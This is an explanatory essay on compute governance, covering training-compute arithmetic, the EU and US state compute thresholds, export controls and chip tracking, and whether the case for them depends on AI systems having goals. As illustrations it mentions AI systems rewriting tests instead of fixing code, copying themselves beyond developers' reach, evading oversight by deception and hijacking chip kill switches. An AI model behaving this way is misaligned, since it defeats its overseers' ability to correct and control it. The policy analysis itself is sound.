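# Compute governance and whether AI systems have goals

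## What is compute governance, and what would make it indifferent to whether AI has goals?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems need. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, describe it as a way to pursue other policy goals, such as limiting misuse, supporting domestic industries and competing with other states. Compute is useful for this because it comes from chips, which are physical goods that few companies can make and that officials can count and withhold, whereas data and software are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, group the possible uses into visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets computing power) and enforcement (making developers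 keep to the rules).

Some supporters of compute governance expect humans to do harm with AI, while others expect AI systems to pursue aims of their own. A chip performs the same arithmetic whichever group is right, so both seem able to support the policy without first settling whether AI systems have goals. How far this is true depends on what the rules measure and what it means to call a rule indifferent.

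### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text as tokens (words or fragments of words), compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. A single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

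A rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, derives the factor of six by counting operations. To produce its guess, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. Working backwards from the error to the correction for each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds about four more operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same estimate, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still treats it as standard.

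Llama 3 405B, a language model from Meta, makes a good worked example because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. When Erben and colleagues included the extra arithmetic that long passages of text require, they got 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent. That is close enough for regulation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reviewed the measurement methods and concluded that the exact choice among them was not critical. By then, the computing power used in notable training runs had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010.

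A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute, because the formula also depends on the number of training tokens. *ÜberWeb* lists a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, at 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and a Qwen model of the same size, trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters, so a very large model of this kind can have a modest compute total.

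Where training ends is less settled. After the main run (pre-training), developers adjust a model so that it follows instructions and performs better at particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would exclude this later computation from the count, partly because it usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended including, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters. They noted that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened by then. Both counts exclude inference compute, the computing power used to run the finished model for its users.

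Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, it alone would need some 3,900 years to train Llama 3 405B. Meta used up to 16,384 newer chips, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations per second, 41 per cent of the hardware's theoretical maximum. At that pace, with no interruptions, training takes about 67 days. With half as many chips, which Meta ran at a slightly faster 430 trillion operations per second each, it would take about 125 days, and the training compute would be the same.

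The same relation also gives the total from the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the length of the run. An outsider can therefore estimate a model's training compute without knowing anything about its design.

### Thresholds, export controls and chip tracking

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or restriction applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, which Llama 3 405B exceeds. Such thresholds are usually meant to cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. The developer's tests then determine which safeguards a model needs. Those tests may involve a capability threshold, which is a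 tested level of some ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, above which further duties apply. Heim and Koessler want two stages because training compute corresponds only roughly to capability, and capability only roughly to risk. A compute threshold is easy to check but crude, so it should carry light duties.

Export controls on chips work further upstream, by banning listed countries and buyers from buying or accessing advanced chips, or by requiring a licence. According to Heim and colleagues, US controls on sales to China aim to hamper the training of frontier models there, since a single training run can take tens of thousands of chips working together. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would set two thresholds based on a chip's power, rather than on the total compute used to train a model. Exporters would need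 a licence above the lower threshold, and sales to countries of concern would be illegal above the higher one. A committee of the US House of Representatives approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Because a buyer can use the same chip to train a model or to run one, export controls restrict inference compute as well as training compute.

Chip tracking covers the technical and administrative checks on where advanced chips are, who uses them and for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats location, user and use as separate problems with separate methods. One of its options for checking location is to have a chip answer signals from servers at known places. Signals take time to travel, so the delay before the answer limits how far away the chip can be. To check users, the exporter can search company records for hidden owners. Use is harder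 to check, and a basic method is to compare what a customer says the chips are for with the customer's actual business. Avellar and Grunewald focus on enforcing US export controls, but they add that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system. For example, a criminal might have a model write software for breaking into a hospital's network, or a government might have one sort citizens for persecution. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Suppose a company asks a system to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the system rewrites the tests instead. If the system finds another workaround each time someone blocks the last one, it is pursuing passed tests rather than the working program the company wanted.

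Loss of control means that a system acts outside its developer's control, whatever the cause. A system might copy itself to a server beyond its developer's reach because a thief instructed it to, because the software around it had a fault, or because it was pursuing an unintended aim. All three are loss of control, but only the last is misalignment. The European Commission's guidance on general-purpose models lists loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that developers must assess.

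Writers on compute governance do not always distinguish these dangers, and often they don't need to. Heim and Koessler mention two of them together when they write that more capable models may pose greater risks "if they are misused or if they pursue misaligned objectives". Heim and colleagues include misuse but not misalignment in their examples of policy goals. Because these are only examples, the omission proves little about what the writers fear, but it shows that compute governance can be introduced without any claim about what AI systems want.

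### The dispute over goals

Defining misalignment, unlike defining misuse, requires a theory of what an AI system is, because the definition refers to the system's aims, and people disagree about whether AI systems have any.

One view is that AI is a tool. A language model turns an input into an output, and the only aims involved are those of the people who built it and the people who prompt it. A model that drafts a plan for winning an election has no stake in the result. If a user asks for the other side's plan a minute later, the model will write that too, which suggests that it has no settled aim of its own.

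The opposing view is that AI systems are, or are becoming, agents with aims that training has instilled. Developers reward a system for reaching outcomes across many tasks, and it could do well on all of them by acquiring a general tendency to pursue some outcome. That outcome may differ from the one the developers intended, because the reward is only a measure of what they wanted. A defender of this view can accept that the election example suggests the system has no aim concerning elections, since the system may still have a different aim, such as getting high ratings from its users.

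A view between these holds that goal-directed behaviour matters and inner states do not. In this sense, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is best predicted by supposing that it steers towards an outcome across changing circumstances. A strong chess program, for example, is best predicted by supposing that it is trying to win. If its opponent changes the opening or sacrifices a piece, it finds another route to checkmate. The prediction works whether or not the program wants anything. An investigator can test for goal-directedness by blocking the usual path to the outcome and watching whether the system finds another, then checking whether a more mundane explanation, such as the repetition of a pattern from the training text, predicts the behaviour just as well. Systems will differ in how goal-directed they are and in the range of situations where they are goal-directed. The chess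 program steers only on the board, and does nothing to stop its opponent from switching off the computer.

This middle position draws objections from both sides. Tests cover only the circumstances that someone has thought to try, and two systems that behave alike in all of them may behave differently elsewhere. Someone who regards AI systems as agents will say that their inner workings determine what they do in untested circumstances, so a regulator cannot ignore those workings. Someone who regards AI systems as tools will say that the steering still serves an instruction, and that the aim still belongs to whoever gave it. This second reply is strong when a system does what its user asked but weak when it steers towards something nobody asked for, which is what worries people who fear misalignment. The behavioural definition lets them say that a system may steer, across changing circumstances,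 towards an outcome its developers did not intend, without making any claim about minds.

### What "indifferent" can mean

Someone who calls a rule indifferent to whether AI has goals may be describing the rule's wording, the argument for it, or its settings.

The claim about wording is that the rule's text does not mention goals. A duty on everyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations meets this condition, since an inspector can apply it using the formula above without any opinion about minds. A duty on makers of "systems that pursue their own objectives" does not meet it. A rule that leaves out goals is easy to write, but the people who write it may still rely on assumptions about them, just as officials who set a speed limit make assumptions about why people drive fast that the limit does not mention.

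The claim about the case is that the argument for having the rule succeeds whether or not AI systems have goals. The stronger claim, about settings, is that the best version of the rule is the same on either view. A rule's settings are its level (how much compute), its trigger (what duty follows, and when) and its target (which developers, buyers or uses it covers).

Let *s* be a complete choice of settings. Let T(*s*) be the rule's net benefit with those settings, compared with having no rule, if AI systems are only tools. Let A(*s*) be the same quantity if some of them pursue aims of their own. A(*s*) includes the effects on misuse, because criminals can still use a system that has its own aims. The case for the rule succeeds on either view if T(*s*) and A(*s*) are both above zero for at least one *s*. The settings are indifferent to whether AI has goals only if the same *s* gives the highest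 value of both. Each group could also want a threshold even though no single *s* is worth having on both views.

Suppose a law requires developers to test any model above a certain training compute for dangerous behaviour. When they should test depends on whether the danger is only misuse or also includes the model pursuing unintended aims. If misuse is the only danger and outsiders can't use the model before its release, testing shortly before release is early enough, unless the model is stolen. Testing a half-trained model would add cost for little gain. If the model may pursue unintended aims, testing should begin during training, because the danger can start once the developer's own staff run the model on the company's computers, perhaps during the 67 days that a training run like Llama's takes. Both schedules are practical because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate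 the total training compute before the run starts.

In an invented example, testing before release is worth 5 if AI systems are only tools and 3 if they are not, while testing from early in training is worth 4 if they are only tools and 8 if they are not. The law's wording counts operations and doesn't mention goals. Either version of the law is better than no law whether or not AI systems have goals, so the case for having one holds in both cases. But the law's settings are not indifferent to goals, because testing before release is better if the systems are only tools and testing from early in training is better if they are not.

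Reading a rule is enough to check its wording. Two other claims need evidence about the dangers and about how the rules work in practice: that the case for compute governance holds whether or not AI systems have goals, and that its best settings are the same either way. The following sections test both claims.

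## Why do people who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment both defend it?

A person who expects terrorists to make a biological weapon with AI and a person who expects an AI system to escape its developers can defend compute governance with the same argument:

1. Serious harm from AI requires a highly capable system.
2. Highly capable systems have required large amounts of training compute.
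3. Governments can govern large amounts of compute.
4. Therefore, governments can limit serious harm from AI by governing compute, whether the harm would come from misuse or from misalignment.

None of the premises is about goals. Premises 1 and 2 state necessary conditions. If serious harm requires a capable system, and building one requires a great deal of compute, then withholding the compute prevents the harm. This strict version fails as soon as somebody trains one dangerous model with little compute. Heim and Koessler hold a looser version, in which more compute tends to bring more capability and more capability tends to bring more risk. On that version, governing compute lowers the risk without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on how strong these two links are.

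### From compute to capability to risk

Heim and Koessler argue that greater capability can raise the risk from both misuse and misaligned objectives. A malicious user can do more with a more capable system, and such a system is harder to stop if it has an unintended aim. They add a third risk, from ordinary failures such as biased answers, which can hurt more people because a capable model is used more widely and relied on more heavily. But more capable models are also more accurate and harder to trick into dropping their safeguards. Heim and Koessler concede that nobody has the data to say whether greater capability raises or lowers the risk from these ordinary failures.

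The evidence linking compute to capability is historical. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 40 to 90, doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on larger clusters of chips, and they kept spending because the results kept improving. Sastry and colleagues cite the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that building human knowledge into AI systems by hand had brought short-term progress, while breakthroughs came more often from simple methods that could use more computing power.

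Premise 2 uses "have required" rather than "require" because the past pattern may not continue. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialised models never needed much, so training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues answer that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable systems at any given time will probably come from a small number of developers, whom a government can regulate through their compute.

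### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues support premise 3 by comparing compute with the other ingredients of an AI model, and with the finished model, on four properties. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
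| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because a large training run takes a large building and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite a supercomputer announced by Amazon's cloud business, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, and its owner has to apply for permits and a power supply. But an owner could build underground, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show which models run inside it.

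A chip is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep other people from using it. Anyone who wants to use one must own it or rent time on it, and the holder can cut off a renter's connection. Two users can't use the same computing power at the same moment. By contrast, anyone who downloads a published dataset or algorithm can pass on a copy for almost nothing. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

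Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up each chip's processing speed, memory capacity and bandwidth to other chips. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for instance, depend on a researcher's field and favour older researchers.

A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival can't appear quickly. Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government with authority over a few such companies can affect nearly every large buyer of chips in the world, whereas text and ideas have no comparable bottleneck.

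The last column of the table shows why Sastry and colleagues don't want to wait until a model is finished. Few developers can make a frontier model, so supply is concentrated, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, hide and run where no regulator is monitoring it.

### The argument without goals, and with them

Suppose that AI systems have no goals, and that a small group of people wants to make a pathogen. The aim comes from the group, which uses a model for the knowledge it needs. Premise 1 then means that the group can't do the damage without a highly capable model. If textbooks and a search engine would serve just as well, controlling the model protects nobody. Under Premise 2, the group can't train a model of its own because it can't afford enough chips. Under Premise 3, officials can find the companies that can afford them and require safeguards before release.

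But the group doesn't have to train anything if it can get hold of someone else's model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and warn that criminals or hostile states could steal a model by hacking or with an insider's help. If AI systems are only tools, the argument therefore also has to assume that whoever trains a model can control who uses it afterwards. The difficulty of controlling this is one reason Sastry and colleagues give for regulating development as well as use. Officials have a good chance of noticing the training run that produced a model, even when they have little hope of finding every computer that runs a stolen copy.

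If a system steers towards an outcome that nobody intended, it can do harm without a malicious user. Premise 1 still holds, but now because a system needs ability to do serious harm when people are trying to stop it. A program that rewrites its tests instead of repairing the software is a nuisance, but the same tendency could be catastrophic in a system that can break into computer networks. For Premise 2, it is enough that systems this able come from large training runs. Those runs don't also have to create goals, because a system with an unintended aim and little ability would be easy to correct.

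Premise 3 matters more in this case, because officials must be able to act before anyone outside the developer has seen the system. Sastry and colleagues write that future models may become able to "autonomously pursue unintended goals" and to spread through networks like a computer worm. They add that the danger may be worse inside a company, where a system could more easily reach private code and its own parameters.

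People who fear misalignment must also assume that the controls work against the AI system itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a regulator could switch chips off remotely, malicious people or misaligned AI systems might take over the switch and disable computing infrastructure that society depends on.

The two versions lead to different worries about the same outcome. If licensing left only three companies able to train frontier models, and all three were careful about their customers and guarded their models well, a person who fears criminals and thinks AI systems are tools could be satisfied, since criminals would have lost access. A person who fears misalignment would still worry, because a single system at one company could cause an accident. A person who fears misuse by governments or by the companies themselves might prefer no licensing at all, because licensing would have put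 the technology in the hands of the people they distrust most.

### A shared reason to act is not a shared rule

Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that governments *can* limit harm by governing compute. It doesn't specify a rule or account for the drawbacks, which Sastry and colleagues discuss at length: officials might learn private things from records of who computes what, trade secrets might leak from those records, small companies might struggle with the paperwork, and whoever controls the chips would gain political power. In terms of the previous section's comparison, the argument gives a reason to think that some settings would reduce harm on either view, but it doesn't show that any of them are worth having.

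Their own paper shows that people can support compute governance while disagreeing about which policies to adopt. Its 19 authors include employees of OpenAI, academics and Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned that AI could endanger civilisation. The paper presents twelve possible mechanisms, from having cloud companies report their largest customers to having several parties vote on whether a risky training run may start. Its authors say they "vary significantly" in their views of which, if any, would be desirable. Opinions elsewhere vary just as widely. Some supporters of compute governance would be content with a notice to a regulator, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears misaligned AI above all, proposes limits on training itself, and some people at AI companies want to slow development down.

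People can agree on what to do while disagreeing on why. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argued that judges with opposed philosophies decide cases by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) defined these as agreements on a result and on relatively narrow explanations for it, without agreement on fundamental principle. For example, people protect an endangered species together although some value nature for its own sake, others want stable ecosystems and others hope for new medicines. They can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and agree that a particular driver broke it, without a theory of punishment.

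Sunstein also described the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it means in practice. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators agree that regulation should be "reasonable" and leave officials who took no part in the agreement to decide what that means. The shared argument for compute governance produces this looser kind of agreement, since "govern compute" is a principle. A law requiring every developer to report training runs above 10^25 operations would be closer to a specific rule like the speed limit. Supporters who agree on the principle may assume they would also agree on the law, but the shared argument doesn't show that they would.

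Agreement on what a rule means would not make it a good rule either. Sunstein gives the example of a law that forbids anyone under 20 to work, which would be clear but unjust and inefficient.

Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They were writing about a different dispute, between people who worry about AI's present effects, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about the long-term effects of far more advanced systems. They argued that the two camps could campaign for the same policies for different reasons. This makes sense when a problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute looks unlikely to end soon, and both conditions arguably hold for the dispute about whether AI systems have goals. Their precedent was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile defences during the Cold War. These scientists kept to concrete policy goals on which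 they agreed, and this helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

Stix and Maas warned that an agreement of this type is brittle, because nobody has worked out the conditions under which it holds. If developers found a safeguard that stopped almost all misuse of their models, people who had supported compute rules only because of misuse could drop their support, and their allies might be surprised to lose them. Stix and Maas also warned that a hasty agreement on one policy can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. A badly drafted agreement may consist of little more than a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They wanted agreements to stay close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

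### Do the two groups agree in practice?

The best test would be to ask experts both whether AI systems will have goals and whether they support particular compute rules. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that covered the goals but not the rules. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and the 111 who replied rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Of these, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

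These percentages add up to more than 100, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of them must have thought both that future AI systems will be tools without goals and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The shared argument depends on this combination of beliefs. One respondent showed how the two can fit together, writing that the pressing risk was unethical use of AI by "evil corporations" and not an evil AI.

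Field's other results are less encouraging for anyone hoping for a broad alliance. The answers fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected tools without goals also tended to say that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. They wanted earlier arrival of artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. So the typical believer in tools had no strong fear of misuse, was less afraid of catastrophe in general, and would presumably be reluctant to slow AI down with rules about chips.

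Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the respondents who knew of instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation), 29 per cent expected AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, which would produce the same gap. When Field gave respondents short texts, including one by a well-known AI researcher on why advanced AI could be dangerous, their opinions hardly changed. His sample is small and may overrepresent people interested in safety, and opinions about AI can shift within months.

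A joint essay offers better evidence of agreement on policy, although from only a few people. Three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon outstrip their makers, discussed their differences with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two sides share. Both want developers to publish their safety measures, independent auditors to examine AI systems, and governments to have the expertise to track the industry. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to make its AI rapidly more capable in secret.

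Both sides agree on a specific practice, which is that auditors should evaluate systems during training as well as at the end of it. People who fear misalignment need that schedule, and the sceptics could accept it because they don't deny the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor signed the statements that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree with the others about how fast AI will advance and whether other controls will keep working if alignment fails.

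The joint essay, however, does not help either side on compute. It mentions no compute threshold, export control or chip tracking, and does not discuss who should get chips. Of the three uses that Sastry and colleagues see for compute governance, it supports the purpose of one, visibility, but does not propose using compute to achieve it. It also records an agreement that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, which is in some tension with limiting access. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their view that includes a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two.

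### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to harmful uses of AI than restrict who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience means that an attack does less damage and people recover from it faster. A bank that phones its customers before making large transfers stops a fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. A hospital with good backups survives an attack on its network whatever tools the attackers used. Unlike limits on compute, these defences keep working when a capable model becomes cheap or leaks.

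This objection is about how much follows from premises 1 to 3, not whether they are true. Harm depends on the victims as well as on capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that risk depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people there are and how well equipped they are, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Restriction can make things worse if it keeps useful systems from defenders. Lifland and colleagues agree in the joint essay that deploying AI may build resilience, because defenders learn how to use it against threats such as cyber-attacks.

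Supporters of compute governance reply that a compute threshold doesn't have to restrict access. In Heim and Koessler's design, crossing it triggers notification of the regulator and testing of the model, and hospitals and banks could use the results to learn what to prepare for. Sastry and colleagues add that governments could use the large, governable systems to protect society from the small, ungovernable ones. If the most capable models appear first in a few big data centres, the people protecting society can have them before attackers do. Supporters also point out that some harms, like those of chemical weapons, are so widespread or so hard to reverse that societies control the ingredients rather than rely on cleaning up afterwards.

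The objection is most convincing when the danger comes from people with limited means. It is less clear whether resilience would also work against a goal-directed system. Lifland, Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the third *AI 2027* writer, think that controls other than alignment help with weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman. A defender of resilience can reply that human attackers also look for ways around a defence, and that computer security has always had to assume an intelligent opponent. This reply is partly right, because the attacker's ability relative to the defenders matters most, and a person with a very capable tool could be as hard to stop as a system with its own goals. Goals still make a difference to deterrence, however, since fear of prison deters people from misusing a tool, and nobody knows of an equivalent threat that would reliably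 deter an AI system.

### The case for open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Many supporters of compute governance see these models as a problem because their makers can't recall them. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting them may reduce safety.

Gomes starts from the uneven distribution of the world's compute. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to run their own AI system. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects regulators to see less than before, because people would turn to unofficial channels,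 depend more on foreign cloud companies, or move to suppliers outside Western regulation.

He also argues that restriction overlooks how easily a model can be changed after training. Researchers have shown that as few as ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, can undo a model's safety training. The method worked on an open-weight model from Meta and on a closed model that OpenAI let customers adjust over the internet. So little extra training falls far below any compute threshold. A rule about large training runs can therefore make the original developer take care but miss the later change that makes the model dangerous.

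Some of Gomes's evidence for displacement is weaker than his argument. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected their employees used prohibited AI tools. The smuggling shows people get around controls, but not that the controls did more harm than good, since without them the same buyers could have bought the chips openly. The survey concerns employers' bans on public AI services, and employees who ignore company policy are a poor guide to what countries would do without open-weight models.

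A person who sees AI purely as a tool has a stronger reason to favour open weights: the worst misuse may come from whoever controls the compute. A government could watch its citizens more easily if they all depended on three companies that it licenses. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can "prop up the powerful" and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing, protecting privacy, and building legal safeguards into every control. With such an exemption, people could still run small open models on their own machines. The dispute would be over the largest models, where people who agree that AI has no goals would support opposite policies depending on whether they fear criminals or governments more.

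Gomes still supports governing compute. He wants to keep the weights open and move the controls into the chips, which would supply cryptographic proof of what they were running and could limit computations without that proof. He thus keeps premise 3 and applies it to using models as well as training them. The proposal would take time to have any effect because the chips people already own can't supply the proof. Gomes lists this old hardware as an unsolved problem, along with protecting civil liberties.

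## Do the laws that use compute thresholds assume that AI has goals?

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, place extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. All four laws cover both misuse and loss of control, and none makes a duty depend on whether a model has goals. But a few phrases come close to assuming that models have them. The American laws refer to models that evade control and use "deceptive techniques", and European guidance mentions "power-seeking".

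### One number, several dangers

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Prighter, *General-purpose AI models*). The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, call the number an "initial threshold". They say officials should adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve (Hannes Snellman, *General-purpose AI models*).

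The Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's reach and its foreseeable harm to society, without mentioning criminals or goals (Springlex, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Recital 110 is more specific and mentions both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 compliance guide, has developers assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

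The American states set their threshold ten times higher than the European one. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as using one core template. Each defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, is above the European threshold and below the American one.

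The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Harms it names |
|---|---|---|---|
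| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society; the Code of Practice adds the four risks above |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, report critical incidents within 15 days | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from help with weapons of the four kinds above, unsupervised cyber-attacks or serious crimes, or a model evading control |
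| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and a disclosure statement naming the company's main owners | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | As in California |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | More than 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Help with weapons of the same four kinds, powerful cyber-attacks, evasion of human control through deception |

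Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The Californian law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the company to publish a single framework for all the dangers. The framework must explain how the company would find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how it manages the risk of the model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" while the company's own staff are using it. A reader worried only about terrorists or only about misaligned AI needs to read just the relevant part.

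The Californian legislature gave its reason for covering both in a finding that refers to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. People who think AI is only a tool can easily accept the word "malfunction", because it is commonly used for machines. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's legislature copied the finding but ended the sentence at "catastrophic risks". The two states have almost the same rule, but only California explains where the danger comes from. This is close to what Sunstein describes as agreement on a result without agreement on the theory behind it. Such agreements are useful here because small differences over definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation, as CSIS warns in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

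### Whose misuse, and which developers?

The state laws cover less misuse than it may appear from the table. They exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", so they offer little to someone who mainly fears a government using AI against its own citizens. They also exclude information that is already public in a similar form, which fits the premise that serious harm requires a highly capable system.

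Cyber-attacks count only if the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal tells a model to attack a power company and then leaves it unsupervised, the attack counts, but it arguably does not if the criminal approves each step, even if the damage is the same. It makes no difference whether the aim came from a person or the model, so an unsupervised attack that nobody ordered would also count.

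The laws also require the safety framework and the summaries of internal risks only from companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses. This exemption suits concerns about misuse by customers better than concerns about a model evading control. For example, a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a very large model and use it only in its own offices. No customers could misuse the model, though an employee or a thief could. But if the model might evade control, it is as dangerous there as it would be at a company with a billion dollars in revenue.

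### Words that come close to assuming goals

California and New York define an AI model as a system that produces outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition leaves open whose objectives these are, so it need not mean that AI has goals. It also covers a spam filter, whose objective is plainly its maker's. The phrase has little effect on which developers have duties, because the compute threshold determines which models are covered.

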